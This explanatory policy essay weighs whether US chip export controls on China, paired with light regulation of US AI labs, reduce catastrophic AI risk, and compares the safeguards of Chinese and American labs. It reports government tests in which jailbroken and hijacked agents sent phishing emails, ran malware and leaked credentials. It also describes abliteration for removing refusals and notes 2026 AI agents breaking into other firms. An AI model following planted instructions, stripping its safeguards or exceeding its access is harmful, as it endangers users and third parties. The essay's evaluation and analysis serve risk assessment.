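# Can denying China computing power while lightly regulating US AI labs reduce catastrophic risk?

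## What does the United States restrict abroad and at home, and which risks are at stake?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. This is a form of compute denial, which uses export controls and related rules to keep a rival country's developers from getting advanced chips or renting time on them. At home, the United States regulates lightly. Its frontier labs, the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that develop the most capable AI models of their time, have few or no federal duties to test their models, report on them, secure them or hold them back. People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control, disagree about whether combining compute denial with light domestic regulation makes one less likely.

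### Compute and the export licence

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Developers also need data, methods and skilled people, but governments have a hard time stopping these at a border. A training method, for example, can be sent as a PDF. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a large training run needs many thousands of them in a building with a large power supply. Very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest layers. A rule that binds a handful of companies therefore reaches most of the world's supply.

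It does not cover every use. Chips are small enough to smuggle, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the result as whack-a-mole, because after Washington put controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly for fear that chips would be diverted to China, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. Developers can also use chips without owning them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips in the mid-2020s could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, where data centres were built to serve them.

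The United States enforces these restrictions through export licences, which are government permissions to ship a listed product to a particular buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter tells BIS what the product is, who will receive it and how it will be used, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the officials' default position. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, and many firms do not bother to apply. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application individually.

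The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though no longer the company's best, from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The rule caps chip performance at a score of 21,000, calculated roughly by multiplying a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score just under 16,000. A second cap limits how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received, so a million H200s shipped to US customers would allow up to half a million to be shipped to China. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, the buyer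 must screen who uses the chips remotely, and an independent US laboratory must check that the chips are what the exporter claims.

These conditions cover supply, performance and access, but not how safely the buyer trains a model or what it does before releasing one. A chip licence limits how much compute a Chinese developer can get. If that reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, it does so indirectly, by preventing the developer from building some models or delaying them.

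### The two halves from 2022 to December 2026

The controls began on 7 October 2022 with two rules that targeted China's access to advanced chips, its supercomputers and its ability to manufacture advanced chips itself, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). The stated reason was military, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) citing "high-end chips used in military applications". In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It later loosened the controls on China itself. On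 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips, and the January 2026 rule put his announcement into effect. In November 2026 the United States tightened the controls again with a rule that requires licences for chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

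The United States restricts AI less at home than abroad. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It gave no official the power to stop a model. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. Some states have passed their own laws, which the administration has tried to eliminate. That effort began with a December 2025 order telling the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed a White House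 accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and, as NDTV Profit notes in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. On that occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The law makes chip export rules much easier to change than rules for US labs. Under the 2018 Act, Commerce can tighten or loosen the chip rules without asking Congress or first inviting public comment; the January rule took effect the day it was published. No comparable statute lets a department order a US lab to test a model or keep it off the market. A president would probably need Congress to pass a law before requiring much more than reporting from US labs.

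The United States neither consistently denies China computing power nor consistently regulates its own AI labs lightly. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released government licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million AI chips for China and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. The Straits Times, in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), lists some of the buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

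If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s and ran together at a third of their peak speed, they would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^26 operations, the amount that used to trigger a report to the US government.

That calculation is based on permits, though. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) adds that none of the chips had arrived by May, and that in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals are good evidence of what Washington was willing to sell in the first half of 2026, but China seems to have gained little compute from them by the middle of the year.

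Federal regulation of US AI labs is light, but the labs are not unregulated. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and ordinary laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else.

US chip export controls and domestic AI rules may both change soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November midterm elections; the new Congress sits from January. Before then, lawmakers from both parties are trying to attach stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and one draft would stop Chinese companies for good from buying the best chips or using them remotely. The many proposals for domestic rules range from compulsory audits to a ban on superintelligence,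 but none has become law. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain, since Republicans hold the White House. Democrats also have fewer than the 60 senators whom most bills need to reach a vote, and neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

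### Three routes to catastrophe

Anyone arguing about whether this policy reduces risk needs to specify which risk, because AI could contribute to a catastrophe in at least three ways, and the actors to worry about differ among them.

The first risk is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause mass harm, for example by designing a pathogen or bringing down a power grid. Such users might be terrorist groups, criminal gangs or governments. They need access to a capable model, which even a small group can get without owning a data centre. A Chinese or American developer could make access easy by securing its model poorly, selling its services without proper checks, or releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

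Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. If this risk grows with what a system can do unsupervised, it is greatest at the developer with the most capable system, which in 2026 is usually an American lab. The signatories of the September accord evidently regard the underlying problem as real. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, reports that the document asks companies to make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and the signing came after AI agents from several companies had broken into other firms. Those break-ins were nowhere near a catastrophe. The risk also depends on how careful a developer is, so a careless developer some months behind could lose control of its system while a careful one in front does not.

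The last route is conflict between states. One government might fear that the other's AI will soon give it a decisive military advantage, and strike before that happens. Or both might hand more and more military decisions to systems they poorly understand, because each expects the other to do so. The main concern here is the two governments, not any particular company. Chip controls affect this route most directly, given their stated military purpose, and they could plausibly lower the risk by keeping China weaker or raise it by making China feel cornered.

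Some real cases will fit more than one category of risk. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model from an American lab and used it for sabotage, that would be misuse by a foreign state, made possible by weak security at a US company, and it might start a war.

The policy lowers catastrophic risk if the worst danger comes from reckless developers abroad and a US lead gives American labs time to be careful later. But if the larger danger comes from US labs, because they build the most capable systems first and under few binding rules, the policy does not address it.

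The two halves of the policy can be adopted separately. Congress could tighten the chip controls and also impose duties on American labs, and the proposals before it point in different directions. Someone who thinks Chinese developers are the more dangerous ones could favour every proposed chip control and still want mandatory audits in California. Defending the present combination therefore requires both a case against selling chips to China and a reason to believe that stricter rules at home would reduce safety more than they improve it. The usual reason is that they would use up the US lead over China.

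## How is a lead over China supposed to make AI safer?

People who defend chip controls on safety grounds usually measure a lead as the number of months a Chinese developer would need to match current American models. A longer lead does not by itself make any system safer, but it helps if developers give up part of it to take more time for safety work, or if it keeps a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it.

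### Two years ahead, six months to spend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained the idea most clearly in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. The host asked how Amodei, who had warned about racing for years, had come to support export controls (Schneider 2025).

Amodei answered that he still feared a race, especially an even one. If the United States and China are level at every stage, each has good reason to keep advancing because AI has such economic and military value, and neither will stop without very strong evidence of danger. Lawmakers face the same pressure. Opponents of AI safety bills in the United States had argued that China would jump ahead if the country slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could slow down without losing the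 race.

A country can gain a lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival. Suppose an American lab is 24 months away from a system that could be dangerous, and a Chinese lab is 30 months away. If the American lab doubles its pace, it arrives in 12 months and leads by 18. If chip controls instead delay the Chinese lab to month 48, the American lab can add six months of safety work to its original schedule, arrive in month 30, and still lead by 18. The lead is the same, but the American lab has 12 months to prepare in the first case and 30 in the second. The dates are invented, but the second case uses Amodei's proportions, a two-year lead of which "maybe" six months could go to making sure the systems are safe.

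He said the plan "may be futile" and that the United States would need some acceleration as well. He thought a lead of more than two years was infeasible, and that even two years would require US labs to stop foreign governments from stealing their best models, which he called quite challenging. He also expected the buffer to be temporary, because Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years. He expected the critical period to come sooner, in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. In the long run he wanted some form of international governance of AI, with the United States negotiating from strength.

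Amodei also suggested in the interview that legislation could make the labs spend those six months on safety. Western companies, he said, can all be brought under the same law, so each can take precautions knowing that its competitors must take them too. No law binds American and Chinese labs in that way. On this account, chip controls let the US pass safety legislation without losing its lead, and that legislation is much of what turns the lead into safety.

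Amodei had made a different argument shortly before, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which was about power. He wrote it the week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get the chips, both the United States and China would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while, and might make the lead permanent, since AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones. Both arguments support the same chip controls, but a lab that is using its AI to build better AI as fast as possible, to make the lead permanent, is not using the lead to be cautious.

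### Anthropic's 2026 version

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) contrasts two futures, one in which the US government has closed the gaps in its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and another in which they are only a few months ahead. Anthropic estimated that the actual American lead at the time of writing was "at least several months", but called such estimates uncertain. It blamed the narrow gap on smuggled chips, Chinese labs' use of chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability.

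The company argues, much as Amodei did on the podcast, that in a neck-and-neck race private labs in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might hesitate to pass safety policies for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic also describes a way to use a lead without slowing research. In April 2026 it gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Even a few months' lead therefore lets defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. That benefit depends on the leading lab choosing not to release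 the model generally, which costs it sales.

Anthropic does not say how much of a 12-to-24-month lead the labs would give up. Amodei's ratio, a quarter of the lead, would come to three to six months. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms for frontier AI, but it does not describe American labs pausing or delaying anything. In the good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. That could happen even if labs gave up part of the lead, as long as controls slowed the Chinese side by more, but Anthropic does not make this argument.

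In its 2028 paper, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment; action against distillation; and support for exports of American AI. None of its recommendations would impose safety requirements on American labs. Anthropic has backed such requirements elsewhere, but the paper doesn't explain how a longer lead would make AI systems safer.

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to hold back. Amodei told ChinaTalk that its main commercial competitors are whoever releases strong models, whether or not the weights are published, and in the 2028 paper the company worries that cheap Chinese models will win customers around the world. Chip controls would weaken those competitors even if the controls did nothing for safety. Amodei denies that controls are a way to avoid competition, and a commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong.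 But that interest is a good reason to want outside evidence where the company is judging itself, especially on whether it would give up months of a lead once it had one.

### Versions from outside the company

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had made the case more starkly in June 2024. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He was thinking of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and quickly produce far more capable successors. He argued that two rivals who entered that period side by side would abandon caution, each fearing that the other would win. He thought losing could mean world conquest by an authoritarian state, so he wanted the democracies to win by a comfortable margin.

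Aschenbrenner (2024) did not want to leave the job to lightly regulated companies. He argued that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and so predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He has a financial stake as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. His political forecast has held up less well than some of his technical ones. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls diverged from the security response he expected.

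Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, regards a lead as the second-best option. He ranks plans for the arrival of very powerful AI from A to D. Plan A relies on an international agreement, and plan B on gaining a secure US lead and using it. In plans C and D, governments do much less and the outcome depends mostly on the leading company. Chip denial fits plan B best. People who use this ranking disagree about whether chip denial helps in plan C, where it would give the leading American company slack that it might not use. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists Greenblatt among the people behind a detailed 2026 proposal, also called Plan A. That proposal depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the proposal's scenario, the US government realises in the late 2020s that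 it has no control over events while the race goes on.

Another safety argument for chip controls does not depend on a lead. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons, arguing that the risk of catastrophe is lower when fewer people control it and that chip controls keep that number down. It proposes ending all chip sales to China but letting Chinese companies rent computing power broadly, with monitoring for dangerous uses. Anyone who wanted a two-year lead would object to the rentals, because a developer can train a strong model on rented chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting worried him less than selling, since a provider can cut off access at once, but he still wanted it stopped, at least on a large scale, before the critical period was over.

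### Five premises

Put together, these texts yield a defence of the present US policy that rests on five claims.

1. **Foreign developers are the larger danger.** Chinese labs might take fewer precautions, or the Chinese government might put powerful AI to worse uses. Amodei holds a version of both views. His buffer argument can survive on less, however. Even if American labs were equally dangerous, a close Chinese rival could still make them less careful than they would otherwise be.

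2. **Denial lengthens the lead.** Fewer chips must lead to weaker or later Chinese models, after allowing for smuggling, rented chips, distillation and China's own chip industry. A larger American advantage in compute counts only to the extent that it becomes an advantage in months of capability.

3. **Domestic rules would shorten it.** Testing, reporting and security requirements take staff and compute, and a regulator who can block a release can cause delay. The size of the cost matters more than its existence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of the concrete demands that safety advocates make at perhaps 1–2%, against a tenfold American advantage in compute.

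4. **The leader will spend the lead on safety.** A chip licence does nothing to bring this about. Quartz reads Amodei's 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" as conceding that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. There is a further difficulty in the word "leader". A lead over China belongs to the country, and an American lab that is only weeks ahead of another American lab cannot spend two years of national lead by itself without losing its place at home.

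5. **Denial does not raise other risks by more.** The controls could make China feel cornered, put an agreement on safety out of reach, or push Chinese companies to build a chip industry that nobody can later restrict. The defence does not need these costs to be zero, only smaller than the benefit.

Even if Chinese labs are more reckless and chip controls slow them by a full year, the policy could still do little for safety if American labs use the year to build stronger models faster.

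### Denial with light rules, or with strict ones?

Chip policy and domestic policy combine in four ways.

| | Light rules for US labs | Strict rules for US labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips denied to China** | Chinese labs have less compute. Each US lab decides how much of the lead to spend on safety. | Chinese labs have less compute. The law makes every large US lab spend some of the lead on testing and security. |
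| **Chips sold to China** | Chinese labs have more compute. US labs race them and set their own safeguards. | Chinese labs have more compute. US labs carry duties that US law does not impose on their Chinese rivals. |

Most of the arguments above compare denying China chips with selling them. If they succeed, they show that the upper row of the table is safer than the lower one. A defender of the present policy must also show that, when chips are denied, light regulation of US labs (the upper left cell) is safer than strict regulation (the upper right). China's access to chips is the same in both cells, so evidence that Chinese labs are careless, or that controls hold them back, can't settle this second comparison. That evidence matters here only because it affects how valuable each month of lead is, and strict rules might shorten the lead.

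Time lost to regulation can still make AI safer. Suppose the lead is 24 months and a testing law delays American labs by six. That leaves 18 months, the same remaining lead Amodei proposed. If the labs would have spent those six months on safety anyway, a law requiring the same work adds no further delay. If they would have spent none of that time on safety, the law makes them use six months of the lead for it.

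Light rules can still reduce risk more than strict ones. Strict rules might force labs to do the wrong work. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that under a fixed list of requirements, labs could spend 95% of their compliance effort on the ones that matter little while larger risks go unanticipated. A law might also delay labs for longer than the safety work justifies. Or the lead might be too short to allow for a delay, since a lab that is five months ahead would finish second if it were delayed by six.

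The more time chip denial gains for American labs, the weaker the case for pairing it with light regulation, unless the rules themselves would be bad. If denial works well and the lead reaches two years, the labs could follow strict rules and still stay ahead, so fear of losing to China is a weak reason to oppose those rules. If denial works badly and the lead is only a few months, that fear is a much better reason, but the lead then leaves hardly any time for extra safety work.

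Some people who want to deny China computing power also want strict supervision of American developers, as part of the same plan. By 2026 Amodei was asking for tighter chip controls, binding tests of frontier models, and government power to block the models' release. Aschenbrenner expected the state to go further and take over the most advanced work.

People who want to deny China computing power while lightly regulating US labs can make a coherent case that doesn't depend on labs using their lead for safety. Silicon Ranch notes that China hawks and protectionists, who see China as an enemy or want to protect American business and security, support chip controls alongside safety researchers. A hawk might add that the worst catastrophe would be war with a stronger authoritarian power, or submission to it, and that a large American advantage deters both, so each month of testing weakens the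 deterrent. This argument concerns conflict between states, and it hardly addresses misuse of American models or loss of control inside an American lab. Anyone who relies on it has to believe that those dangers are smaller, or that the companies will manage them without being told to.

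## Are Chinese developers more reckless than American ones?

The first premise of the case for current policy is that foreign developers are more dangerous. People who accept it usually believe that Chinese labs test less, disclose less and release models with weaker safeguards than American labs. Evaluators can check part of this by sending the same harmful requests to models from both countries and counting how many they answer, and by comparing what the companies publish about their testing. The leading American labs do better on most of these measures. How much this matters for catastrophic risk depends on what the less careful labs' models can do and who can get them.

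### What the models refuse

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. One test used a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

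CAISI also tested hijacking. When a model works as an agent, reading a user's email and running programs, an attacker can plant instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

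There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The Commerce Department also runs the chip controls, and its announcement of the results quoted the secretary celebrating American dominance. The 8% figure also pools several American models, which may differ. But small choices in the test set-up can't explain a gap of 94% to 8%, and anyone who doubts the DeepSeek result can download the model and test it.

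A test of a later Chinese model had a similar result. In April 2026 outside researchers published an assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to Anthropic, K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, gives no percentages. A failure to refuse doesn't show that the answer would have helped anyone build a weapon.

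By the summer, the evidence was more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it, but an automated system that kept searching for new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the closed American models.

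GLM-5.2 did much worse when requests didn't state a harmful purpose. It never refused in ten tasks that asked it to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, even though each task could run to 300 turns. Security researchers do the same work for good reasons, so refusing isn't always right. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones.

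In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with only the safeguards trained into them. The American models also had the filters that ordinary customers meet, including programs that screen for dangerous subjects. Someone using Z.ai's own service might meet more resistance than CAISI did, so the comparison is a poor measure of how hard each company tries to prevent misuse. It better measures the risk of misuse, because a person planning an attack would pick the unfiltered copy.

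The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in July 2026 to test Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot may have responded since. At the end of October, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, listed an item titled "Kimi curbs cyber offense".

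### What the companies publish

Refusal tests cover only the finished model. A careful developer also looks for dangerous abilities before release and tells outsiders what it found. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In 2026, Z.ai reported strong coding scores for GLM-5.2 but, as CAISI notes, no results for safeguards, hijacking or cyber capability.

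The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most recent index to grade firms from both countries. Seven experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Scores follow the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
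|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

The five American firms average about 1.8 and the three Chinese firms about 0.7, which gives some support to the view that Chinese developers are more reckless. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored above xAI overall, and above Meta on current harms. The company that built a model is therefore a better indicator of carelessness than the country it came from.

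Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a firm that tests carefully but publishes nothing will score badly. The index also leaves out Moonshot, whose models have done poorly in the refusal tests. A high ranking doesn't mean a firm has no safety problems. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

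### Once the weights are out

Chinese companies also differ from the leading American ones in how they release models. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot release open-weight models. Brookings fellow Chan says in *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI* that Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate open models.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, add filters or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people run on their own machines. Those people can also stop the model from refusing requests, either by retraining it or by abliteration, which finds and removes the internal pattern the model produces when it refuses. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. If someone later finds a dangerous ability, the developer can't undo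 the release, because other people already have copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be managed.

American firms also publish model weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss, Meta has released open models for years, and Google and Nvidia publish their Gemma and Nemotron families. These can reach more people than the Chinese models do. According to CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after release as gpt-oss had at the same age, and about 10% as many as DeepSeek's R1. But the American labs have mostly kept their strongest models closed, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have published the weights of their best or nearly best models.

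Not every open release is careless. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials in Beijing did not regard open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and points to benefits for China such as goodwill and the use of its models in software worldwide. If those models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the decision to release them openly was reasonable. Open release would become dangerous if the companies continued it as their models improved. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are already moving towards keeping their best models private, although it has an interest in saying otherwise.

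### China's rules

On paper, China regulates AI companies more than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

The duty is a weaker safeguard against catastrophe than it looks. It applies to services for the public, so it does not cover models that a lab uses only internally, where a loss of control might well begin. Many of the standards also concern politics. The advocacy group Human Rights in China cites a finding that China's AI safety frameworks treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk (HRIC 2026). A developer can work hard to meet such standards without learning whether its model helps people make pathogens.

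Other Chinese work does address catastrophic risk. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed safety commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to those of developers elsewhere. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), a government-backed research institute, wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI and used it to assess models for much the same dangers that American labs' frameworks cover, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

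By autumn 2026, China's regulator and some of its AI companies shared this concern. Concordia AI's headlines for September and October report that the regulator flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks. They also report a third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says officials may sort open models into tiers by risk.

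Most of this isn't binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that after issuing its generative AI rules, the regulator did not rush into new binding law, preferring to steer through a technical committee's framework. A voluntary framework in China deserves the same skepticism as a voluntary accord in Washington. Beijing's motives are also in some doubt. When reports of possible limits on Chinese open models appeared around July's World AI Conference, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether Beijing was worried about alignment or about foreigners getting Chinese know-how.

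Whatever the motives, the labs' safeguards seem to be changing. Concordia AI tracks the risks of models from 15 leading American and Chinese developers, as *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains. Its main finding in May 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. GLM-5.2's refusals fit the improvement in misuse safeguards, but the lack of progress on loss of control is a worry about developers in both countries.

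### Would a country racing at any cost turn down chips?

A government can also make its labs reckless by pushing them to build superintelligence first. Some people doubt that Beijing is doing this. They most often cite Nvidia's H200 chip, which Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying after Washington allowed its sale to China. They argue that a government that believed it was racing to build superintelligence would have taken every chip on offer.

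The rival explanation is that Beijing wants its own chip industry. Each H200 Alibaba buys is an order Huawei doesn't get, and it leaves Alibaba dependent on a supplier Washington can cut off. That worry is reasonable, since Washington changed its chip rules twice in 2026. China's drive for self-sufficiency also predates the export controls. As Anthropic points out, the Made in China 2025 programme and the national chip investment fund both began years earlier.

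The labs don't seem reluctant to buy high-end chips. Alvin Wang Graylin's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026) found that they still want more, and that the shortage forces them to spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic hardware. The US licensing records, which include requests for millions of chips, are consistent with this. So the resistance came from the government, which had an industrial reason that explains it without any concern for safety.

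Beijing's decision to turn down H200s is still decent evidence that it is planning for a long competition. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With so small a domestic alternative, turning down H200s reduces Chinese labs' capability now in exchange for independence later, which would be an odd choice for a government that expected the contest to be settled by 2027. But the decision is very weak evidence that Beijing is being careful. A cautious government might, for example, cap the size of training runs, even on Chinese chips.

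Statements from Chinese leaders are similarly ambiguous. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's top seven officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, but a country that is behind has an obvious reason to call for restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It warns that an American sprint to win the race could provoke China to join it.

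Anthropic disagrees about China's ambition, describing a Communist Party determined to make the country the leading AI power, with tens of billions of dollars behind the effort. But the programmes it names, the AI+ Initiative and "embodied intelligence", aim to put AI to work in the economy and the state. A country can compete hard for adoption without hurrying towards superintelligence. If China is doing that, a US lab that rushes because it expects China to race to superintelligence is taking an unnecessary risk.

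### Less careful and less capable

A careless lab can be less dangerous than a more careful one if its models are less capable. For loss of control, a poorly tested model that can't sustain a long attack is less of a threat than a moderately well-tested one that can.

Chinese labs' systems were still some way behind American ones in capability in mid-2026. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. In the joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 browser-engine flaws, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The top American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

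So the most worrying systems for loss of control are American, as were the AI agents that broke into other companies in 2026. The Future of Life Institute grades American labs as more careful than Chinese ones, but on existential safety, the domain closest to loss of control, the best American grade is a D+ and every Chinese firm it graded got an F. It is unclear whether that difference makes up for the American lead of eight months in capability. A Chinese lab that reached today's American level with today's Chinese precautions would probably be more dangerous than its American counterpart, and that is the strongest version of the first premise that is still defensible.

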